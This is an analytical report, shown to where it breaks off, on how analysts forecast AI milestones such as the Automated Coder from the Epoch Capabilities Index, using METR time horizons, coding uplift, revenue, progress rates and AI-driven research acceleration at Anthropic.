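METR's measurements give lower figures. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 5.9 times while the ECI rose by 24.2 points, or 4.1 points per doubling. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled 1.75 times while the ECI rose by 5.6 points, or 3.2 points per doubling. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 214-minute horizon for GPT-5 does not. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the points per doubling would become 4.3 and 2.7, which are even further apart.

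This could mean that horizons now grow faster relative to the index, but the evidence is weak. If Claude Opus 4.6's true ECI were 1.5 points higher, which is well within the usual margin of error, the second figure would be 4.1 too. The two measures are also no longer fully separate, because the index now includes METR's horizons.

The doubtful figure matters for a forecast because the threshold is several doublings away. Kwa and colleagues chose a 167-hour working month as their marker for long tasks, which is 3.8 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The first four rows of the table start from that model and apply each rate in turn, while the last row uses the formula directly.

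| Basis of the conversion | ECI points per doubling | ECI at a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's values, GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 | 168 |
| METR's values, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 4.1 | 171 |
| Slope of Ho and colleagues' formula | 4.5 | 173 |
| Epoch AI's launch guidance | 5 | 175 |
| Ho and colleagues' full formula | 4.5 | 176 |

The top and bottom rows differ by eight points, or about seven months of progress, even though everyone in this comparison agrees on how to define the threshold.

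New measurements can't settle the matter soon, because the 167-hour marker is about ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with no upper figure.

An index can help when models' time horizons become too long to measure, because the models still receive index scores. But the forecaster must then convert those scores to horizons using a relationship fitted to earlier models, and nobody can check whether it still holds.

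### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, call this use of an outside quantity "capability anchoring". In their account, the analyst first estimates how difficult each task is for AI, then works out how difficulty depends on the outside quantity (here, human time), and finally finds the human time at which a given model has a 50% chance of success.

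They propose five questions to ask of any such anchor:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
- Can one number per task and one per model describe who succeeds at what?
- Does the outside quantity mean the same thing on every task, and has somebody measured it well?
- Does it predict which tasks AI will find hard?
- Is the relation the same everywhere, so that equal steps in the outside quantity can be read as equal steps in capability?

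Nguyen and Fithian assume favourable answers to the first three questions and test the other two on METR's data for 26 AI models. The time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for AI well over the whole range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is only slightly harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A true zero makes "ten times as long" meaningful, but the same ratio can still represent different gains in capability at different lengths.

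METR's usual method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so it can't show the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, the estimated horizons of several models in the 2–15 minute range moved outside METR's 95% intervals. This range includes GPT-4, the lower end of one of the calculations above. The curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of these mid-range models, but for most individual models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

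Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on METR's tasks as a Rasch model would, without expressing it as a length of time. After a change of zero and unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's horizons thus behave like ability scores labelled in minutes. The R² of 0.85 between those horizons and the raw scale therefore shows mainly that two capability scales agree. It is weaker evidence that a given index score corresponds to a given length of human work.

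The relation could also change beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect it to stay straight. The 167-hour marker would be reached at a lower ECI than the one in the table if tasks of 100 hours are hardly harder for AI than tasks of 30 hours, perhaps because both consist of many similar steps, and at a higher ECI if long projects require something that shorter tasks do not test.

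Human time looks like a weaker anchor outside software. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, human time had little correlation with AI success. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier, less structured tasks. A 167-hour threshold therefore applies to software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

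### Which horizon is long enough?

Even if the conversion were exact, a forecaster predicting when programming will be automated would still need to know how long a time horizon automation requires.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In earlier forecasts, the group derived the date from METR's time horizons, but it now considers it unclear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does.

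Its members' estimates have varied widely. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives two forecasters' estimates of the horizon, at an 80% success rate, needed for a superhuman coder, which is a similar but somewhat stronger milestone. Eli Lifland's central estimate was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours.

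The two central estimates, a month and a half and ten years, differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that is a gap of 28 points, which the frontier takes more than two years to cover at 13.1 points a year. Lifland's own interval spans almost 14 doublings, or nearly five years at the same rate.

These judgements also change as new models appear. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, had required an 80% horizon of three years for the Automated Coder. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change alone lowers the threshold by about seven ECI points and brings the forecast date forward by about half a year. The revision may well have been sensible, but he based it on using the model, not on any measurement of which horizon is enough.

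### Coding uplift

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project switched to coding uplift as its preferred way of placing the milestone. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no speed-up, so uplift minus 1 is the quantity with a natural zero.

The group's simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant pace. The wait is then

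wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The milestone would then arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The group's full model puts the uplift at the milestone at 32x in the median case. The simple version uses 20x because companies can also use AI for tasks that it does less efficiently than people. Raising the target from 20x to 32x delays the predicted date by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the target is the main advantage of uplift over time horizons, where the disputed targets were 80 times apart.

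The present value causes more trouble. The next table keeps the other two inputs fixed and varies only today's uplift.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait for 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 1.2x | High end of the same study | 33 months |
| 1.7x | Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 months |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's central estimate | 21 months |
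| 4x | Survey of Anthropic employees, April 2026 | 13 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. METR believed its figures were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join the study. The Anthropic figure is probably too high, since employees may overestimate how much their company's product helps them. Switching from one source to the other moves the forecast date by two and a half years. When uplift is small, subtracting 1 magnifies the relative difference between estimates. Values of 1.04x and 1.2x become 0.04 and 0.2, a fivefold difference in the quantity that has to grow.

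The doubling time is also based on little data. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the 1.25x is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. The later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was also above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

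He argues that employees' exaggeration should not matter much unless it has grown over time. This is right if they exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. If they exaggerate the uplift itself by a constant factor, the growth rate changes too. For example, if every reported uplift were 20% too high, the true values would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two.

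A forecaster can express the result as an index threshold, although the simple version doesn't need one. The AI Futures Project puts the current frontier at 161 ECI points, rising by 15 points a year. The threshold would be the frontier's level 21 months later, about 188. If today's uplift is only 1.04x, the threshold would be about 217 by the same calculation.

### Does a speed-up show that AI can work alone?

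One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a coding speed-up is weak evidence of whether a company could do without its programmers, because any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is still zero. A reply defended speed-up as a proxy, arguing that AI gradually takes on more of the work until it can do all of it.

A simplified calculation supports the objection. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and leaves 5% to people. The engineers are now 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's target. But if the company dismissed them, the last 5% of the software would never be written. On the milestone's definition, the company should therefore keep the engineers.

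An AI system could also meet the definition while the engineers' measured uplift is modest. If it could do every coding task by itself, but only slightly faster than the human staff, the company would get more done with the AI than with the staff. The reader who raised the objection later added that managers might start giving work directly to AI long before uplift reaches 32x, or that the best programmers might pass 32x long before any manager does this.

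The full model handles part of this problem. It represents coding as tasks of varying difficulty, with more capable AI able to do a larger share of them. The current uplift fixes one unknown, and the rate at which uplift is growing constrains how the difficulties are spread. The model then calculates the capability at which AI can do every task. The group chose a curve that lets the share reach 100% because it thinks AI will eventually do all coding tasks. That is a reasonable long-run expectation, but the date depends on how hard the last few tasks are, and today's uplift comes mostly from the easy ones.

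### Revenue

The AI Futures Project's remaining method converts the index into money. It fits an exponential curve from the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI company, and a member of the group then guesses how much revenue that company would have on reaching the milestone. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. With the frontier at 161, the threshold is

ECI = 161 + 15 × log₁₀(target revenue / present revenue)

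The threshold is 176 if the milestone corresponds to ten times today's revenue, and 191 if it corresponds to a hundred times. At 15 points a year, the frontier would reach 191 one year after it reached 176.

Little evidence supports the guess. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested a more concrete marker, the point at which revenue from AI coding is about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. This would at least compare AI with the people it might replace, but low prices could keep revenue below the marker even after AI had taken over their work.

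The fitted curve also leaves out other causes of revenue growth. The group names the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models, and the profit margin on that service. It says revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI even if both stayed constant. Readers pointed out that new customers and generous financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition between similar models could hold revenue down even as capability improved.

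These causes are hard to separate using past data. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year while the frontier gained about 15 points a year, and anything else that grew tenfold a year over the same period would show the same relation to the index. The group expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. If the frontier still gains 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in revenue would then take 18 to 21 points instead of 15, and a threshold at a hundred times today's revenue would move from 191 to between 197 and 204.

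### How the model connects the index to computing power

Internally, the full AI Futures model tracks effective compute rather than index scores. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. If new methods reach the same capability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

The group converts effective compute to the ECI with a straight line in the logarithm. Let E be effective compute, E₀ its present value and g the number of tenfold increases per year at the current pace. Then

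ECI = 161 + (15/g) × log₁₀(E/E₀)

At present, E equals E₀ and the formula gives 161. A year later, at the current pace, log₁₀(E/E₀) equals g and the formula gives 176. So the formula matches today's level and growth rate. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would add 15 ECI points if g were 1, and 10 if g were 1.5.

Two facts about the present determine the line's two constants, so they can't also test whether the line is straight. A curve that flattens next year could have the same height and slope today. Ho and colleagues provide some separate evidence. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training method stayed the same, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of between 7 and 11 points when converted to the ECI. However, each generation supplied only about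 four models, all far below today's frontier.

Defining effective compute also requires a measure of capability, because "the same capability with less computing power" has no meaning without one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and now shows the ECI by default on its website. It also increasingly doubts that a single amount of training compute determines capability. The straight line therefore only displays the model's results in ECI points and gives no independent evidence of how much capability those points represent.

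### Did the three methods agree independently?

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident in his forecast. He said he had only guessed the inputs, without first working out what dates they would produce.

How long a time horizon, how much uplift and how much revenue the milestone requires are different questions, and an error in one answer need not affect the others. But the same person answered all three. He had published a median of mid-2028 based on time horizons a few months earlier, so he knew roughly what date his view of the milestone implied. The group's members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did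 look at the results of the simple uplift version before setting his own uplift inputs.

The three methods share most of the rest of the calculation, including the projections of computing power, research staff and software progress, and the assumptions about how far AI will speed up AI research. The ECI is also an input to the revenue curve, and an Anthropic version of it was used to correct the uplift doubling time. The evidence overlaps too, because all three methods draw on data about Anthropic's models, employees or sales.

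Close agreement is also less reassuring when each method is very uncertain. A reader quoted the model website's uplift-based forecast for Kokotajlo as a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 10% chance after May 2031. If three unrelated methods each had errors of that size, their medians would usually be much further apart than a few months. Either the stated ranges are too wide, the agreement was partly luck, or the methods share their errors, which is the most likely explanation because they have inputs in common.

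Kokotajlo also mentions a fourth method that gives a similar date. The group estimates that events have moved at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's speed, the date would be early 2028. This method uses a scenario instead of a threshold, but the scenario's original date came from the same group's earlier forecasts.

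The agreement is still some evidence about the thresholds, because very different dates would have shown that at least one threshold was badly wrong. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of progress, which the three methods have in common. If AI progress slowed to half its current speed, all three dates would move later together, and the methods would still agree.

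## What must be assumed about the pace of progress?

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold score, the crossing date depends on how fast the frontier rises towards it. Most of the examples so far use a rate of 13.1 ECI points a year, the average that Ho and colleagues found over their whole period. Other published rates range from 6 to more than 16 points a year, although they come from much the same benchmark results. They differ because analysts choose different models, years and curves.

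### Which models, years and curves

A frontier series usually includes a model only if it beat every earlier release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares this method with three others. The first uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the second takes the best score available on each day. The third is also daily but draws a straight line between records, so that a run of frequent small releases doesn't look like faster progress. All four methods led to the same broad conclusions.

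The estimated pace depends on the end date, because the top score changes only when a model sets a new record. At the end of August 2026, the record ECI was 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That was 12.5 points above GPT-5, which works out to 11.7 points a year since GPT-5's release. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 167, and the same calculation gave 15.8 points a year. A line fitted through many models is less sensitive to a single release.

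The slope of a fitted line depends on where the line starts. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a straight line through them rises by 14 points a year. A line through only the eight models from GPT-5 onward rises by about 17. Starting the line before 2023 would make it less reliable, because Epoch AI warns that scores from that period are highly uncertain.

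A window that starts just before a sudden jump is especially misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130 points. Less than three months later, o1-mini, one of the first models to reason step by step before answering, scored 136.6. The frontier gained 16.5 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, but only 14.9 from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The first figure is higher because it counts a one-time jump as part of the normal yearly pace.

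The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI fitted eight shapes, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. On three of its four measures of capability, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later scores best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

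### Published rates and the dates they give

Ho and colleagues estimate that progress averaged 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They estimate a rate of 0.689 after the break in April 2024. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

The last column of the table shows how long it would take to gain 21 points at each rate. That is the difference between GPT-6 Astra's score and 188, the threshold implied by Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift.

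| Rate | ECI points a year | Wait for 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole period | 13.1 (10.7 to 16.0) | 19 months (16 to 24) |
| Before the break in April 2024 | 8.4 | 30 months |
| After the break | 16.4 | 15 months |
| Frontier since September 2024 | 14 | 18 months |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 42 months |
| AI Futures Project | 15 | 17 months |

The waits differ by only four months if we exclude the two slow rates, which describe older kinds of models. The interval around the whole-period average is twice as wide.

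The choice of rate matters more when the gap is larger. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's study of human baselines put GPT-5 at 2.81 and its Top Performers at 4.53, a gap of 1.72 units. The frontier would close this gap in about September 2028 at 0.55 units a year, or in about February 2028 at 0.689. The lab's forecast of October 2027 implies a rate of about 0.8.

However, these rates come from different fits, whose units differ in size. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 is 0.98 units in Ho and colleagues' fit and a little under 1.27 in the lab's. A rate of 0.55 on the first scale is therefore roughly 0.7 on the second, which moves the date from September 2028 to January 2028. Likewise, 0.689 becomes almost 0.9, which gives July 2027. The difference in units caused most of the apparent disagreement between the forecast based on 0.55 and the lab's.

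### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI links the acceleration of April 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. The timing fits only loosely, since the estimated break came about five months before the first reasoning models. The break in METR's time horizons came shortly after them.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from individual maths questions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. For time horizons, Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which is a speed-up of 75%, compared with Epoch AI's 40%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR based its first suggestion of a faster trend on only six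 data points, but its January 2026 update supported the suggestion with more models and longer tasks.

Lewis suspects a rival explanation, that the index does not fully correct for the steeper slopes of newer benchmarks. If all progress after the break were measured on those benchmarks, the fit would have to understate their slopes by roughly half to produce the whole acceleration of 1.95. Lewis estimates that the newer slopes are 1.5 times as steep with the penalty on large values and 2 times as steep without it, which suggests a smaller error. Correcting for the difference between these estimates would reduce the acceleration from 1.95 to about 1.5, so steeper slopes would explain only part of it.

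Lewis doubts that the agreement between METR's time horizons and the ECI is independent support, even though the two use different tasks. METR's collection combines very short tasks with longer ones, and he thinks the longer ones separate models more sharply. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and another 97%. On a one-step task they are two percentage points apart, but on a 20-step task where every step must succeed, they score 36% and 54%. Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

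WeirdML is the one measure that shows no acceleration, and either side can explain why. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. It doesn't join old tests to new ones, so on his account it should show no false acceleration.

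Comparing models from the same period avoids most of the errors that come from linking old tests to new ones. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best model without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. The size of that lead still depends on how many maths and programming tests the index includes, but linking errors are unlikely to explain it. Progress in these fields therefore probably did accelerate, though the acceleration may be smaller than the published figures. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

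The dispute matters far less for a straight-line forecast than for an accelerating curve fitted through 2024. For a straight line, the rate since 2024 is the better guide on either view, provided that future benchmarks resemble recent ones, because the newer benchmarks determine the part of the scale that contains both the current frontier and the threshold. An accelerating curve, however, assumes that whatever happened in 2024 will keep happening.

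### Computing power and better methods

A trend line gives no reason for progress to continue. To look for one, Ho and colleagues split capability into two parts:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the amount of computation used to train the model, and k is the capability gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of F. The remaining part, b, represents the quality of the methods. Models trained with the same methods have the same b, so comparing small and large versions gives k. The average k across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168.

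Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Better methods thus reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Ho and colleagues regard this as highly uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1 to 50. Their figure for the yearly gain from better methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

Taking yearly changes on both sides of the equation gives

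rate = k × (yearly growth in ln F) + (yearly gain in b)

If the total rate is 0.55 and methods contribute 0.297, computing power contributes the remaining 0.253. Dividing this by 0.168 gives a growth in ln F of 1.51, so training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year. The split is approximate because Ho and colleagues estimated the total and the contribution of methods on somewhat different sets of models.

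If the growth rate of ln F halved, training computation would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The contribution from computing power would fall to 0.127 raw units a year and the total rate to 0.42, or about 10 ECI points a year. A threshold as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4 would then take 2.5 years to reach instead of 1.9. The next table repeats the calculation for each generation of Llama models, keeping the initial total at 0.55.

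| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from methods | Rate after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 7 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 8 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 4 months |

These delays could be too short, because researchers also need computing power to try out new methods. If progress in methods also slowed by half, the total rate would halve and the wait would double to 3.8 years. Ho and colleagues name a slowdown in computing power as one way their forecast could fail.

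Treating b as a pure measure of better methods is also risky, because it includes everything that training computation does not explain, such as better data or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A new source of improvement can raise b quickly for a year or two and then run out. The equation also assumes that k is the same for small and large models, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

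### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that help with research could raise the rate of progress, and the most detailed evidence so far comes from a single company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

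METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

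If computing power kept growing at the same rate, the whole speed-up must appear in b. Suppose Anthropic's progress had the same two parts as Ho and colleagues' frontier trend. If the total rate rose by a factor of 1.9, from 0.55 to 1.05, and computing power still contributed 0.253, the gain from b would have to rise from 0.297 to 0.79. That means everything other than training computation would have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before.

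Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

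Another reason for caution is that a company can gain points faster by catching up, without the frontier moving any faster. In Epoch AI's public ECI scores, Anthropic gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, or 1.4 times if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, while Claude Fable 5 set a record, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

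A forecaster should therefore not double the frontier's rate. At 14 points a year, a gain of 21 points takes 18 months. Progress 1.4 times as fast would shorten this to 13 months, and progress 1.9 times as fast to about nine and a half. Multiplying the rate also risks counting the speed-up twice, because a rate fitted to recent models already includes some of the help that AI gave in building them. The AI Futures Project changed its model because it had treated the present rate as the rate people would achieve without AI.

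If AI keeps making research faster, the rate itself will rise. Let r be the present rate, Δ the distance to the threshold and g the rate's own growth per year. After w years, the frontier has gained r(e^(gw) − 1)/g points. Setting this equal to Δ gives

w = ln(1 + gΔ/r) / g

If the rate starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the 21 points take 12 months instead of 18. If it doubles every two years, they take 14 or 15 months. Both estimates also assume that the rate will keep rising. METR saw no evidence that a major bottleneck would arise in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

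### Release dates and internal dates

Frontier trends normally use model release dates, but a model exists before the public can use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models from METR's assessment that were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October.

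Including unreleased models can change the estimated rate of progress as well as the latest score. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden step and no lasting acceleration. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If the lag between internal use and release is constant, both series rise at the same rate, and the release-based crossing date comes later by exactly that lag. If the lag is growing, the public series rises more slowly. Let r be the internal rate and L the lag at time t. The best released model then has the score that the internal frontier had at time t − L, so the public rate is

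r × (1 − change in L per year)

Suppose the internal frontier gains 14 points a year while the public frontier's lag behind it grows from two months to six. The public frontier then gains only about 9 points that year, two thirds as much. If the lag later shrank again, the public frontier would seem to accelerate even though research continued at the same pace.

A forecaster therefore has to date every model by the same event. If a series uses release dates for old models and the end of training for new ones, the gap between the two groups looks shorter than it was, and progress looks faster. The forecaster should also state which event they are predicting. The date a model first exists inside a company matters for when AI could start speeding up that company's research, while the release date matters for its effect on customers.

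### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions affect a forecast in different ways.

A pause of known length adds to the wait but leaves the rate unchanged afterwards:

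crossing date = t0 + pause + (T − S)/r

A pause of two weeks delays the crossing date by two weeks at most. The delay is shorter if researchers use the time to prepare the next training run, and there may be no delay if another developer would have reached the threshold first. A pause without an end date cannot go into the formula until somebody assumes how long it will last.

When a developer withholds a model, the public date for its capabilities is delayed, but the developer may still use it for research. An index of public models can therefore flatten while internal progress speeds up.

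KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September 2026 to improve their models more slowly. If a lasting slowdown cut the frontier's rate by a quarter, from 14 to 10.5 points a year, a 21-point gain would take 24 months instead of 18. Such a slowdown would delay distant thresholds more than near ones, whereas a fixed pause would delay them all equally.

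Nobody can use a capability index to estimate how likely AI development is to be paused or regulated. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who wants to know when a milestone will actually arrive has to add their own estimate of pauses and regulation.

### Thresholds defined by a rate

A forecaster or a company can use a rate of progress as the threshold instead of a score. Anthropic, for example, uses a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold for automated research. Such a threshold needs no human baseline, time horizon or revenue figure. It compares two slopes on the same index, and the ratio between them stays the same if the index's zero or unit changes.

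Anthropic has reported such ratios in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each new model. According to thezvi, the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. Infobae gives 1.7 for the later Claude Haiku 5.5 card.

The ratio depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. A company whose models now gain 26 ECI points a year is progressing at 3.1 times the frontier's rate before April 2024, twice Ho and colleagues' long-run average, and 1.6 times the rate since April 2024. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present acceleration look larger. A rate-based threshold therefore needs explicit, fixed baseline years.

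The definition of the threshold also has to include how long the faster pace must last. METR's 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025. If the speed-up grew steadily from nothing over that year, the pace at the end would be 2.8 times the old one. If it came all at once at the start, the pace would have been 1.9 times the old one throughout. The company would have passed a threshold of 2 only in the first case, although the average is the same in both.

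Unequal gaps in the index can matter here too. Between the two periods METR compares, the middle of Anthropic's range rose by about 18 points on the public ECI. If each further point stood for 1% more capability than the one before, a measured ratio of 1.9 would correspond to 2.3 in capability, and if each stood for 1% less, to 1.6. A distortion this mild could go unnoticed in past scores, yet it determines whether the company's ratio is above or below 2.

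The threshold is harder to apply if only acceleration caused by AI counts. A ratio of 1.9 means the pace has risen by 0.9 times its old level. If AI caused 80% of that rise, as METR roughly estimates, AI alone brought the pace to 1.72 times the old level. At that share, the total ratio would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. The rest of the rise could come from more staff, better data or a new training method, and the index cannot separate these causes. METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

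Staff surveys don't settle the question either. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and speeding up individual researchers does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026 for relying on a small survey with coarse questions and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

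The dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference in the estimated speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2, called it more likely too high than too low, and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

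Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

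## How uncertain is the resulting date?

The rate of progress, the frontier's current score and the threshold score are all uncertain, and an error in any of them changes the crossing date. A forecaster who knows roughly how large each error is can work out a range of dates and see which number most needs better evidence.

### How the errors combine

Let Δ be the gap between the threshold and the current score, and r the rate. The wait is then w = Δ/r. If the gap is wrong by a small amount dΔ and the rate by dr, the wait is wrong by approximately

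dw = dΔ/r − Δ × dr/r²

Overestimating the gap makes the wait too long, and overestimating the rate makes it too short.

Statisticians measure the typical size of an error by its variance, which is the average squared error, or by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Squaring the expression for dw gives a term for the gap, a term for the rate and a term that multiplies the two errors together. If the errors are independent, their product averages out to zero, which leaves

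variance of w ≈ (variance of Δ)/r² + Δ² × (variance of r)/r⁴

The variance of the gap between the threshold and the current score is the sum of their variances if their errors are independent.

### A hypothetical forecast

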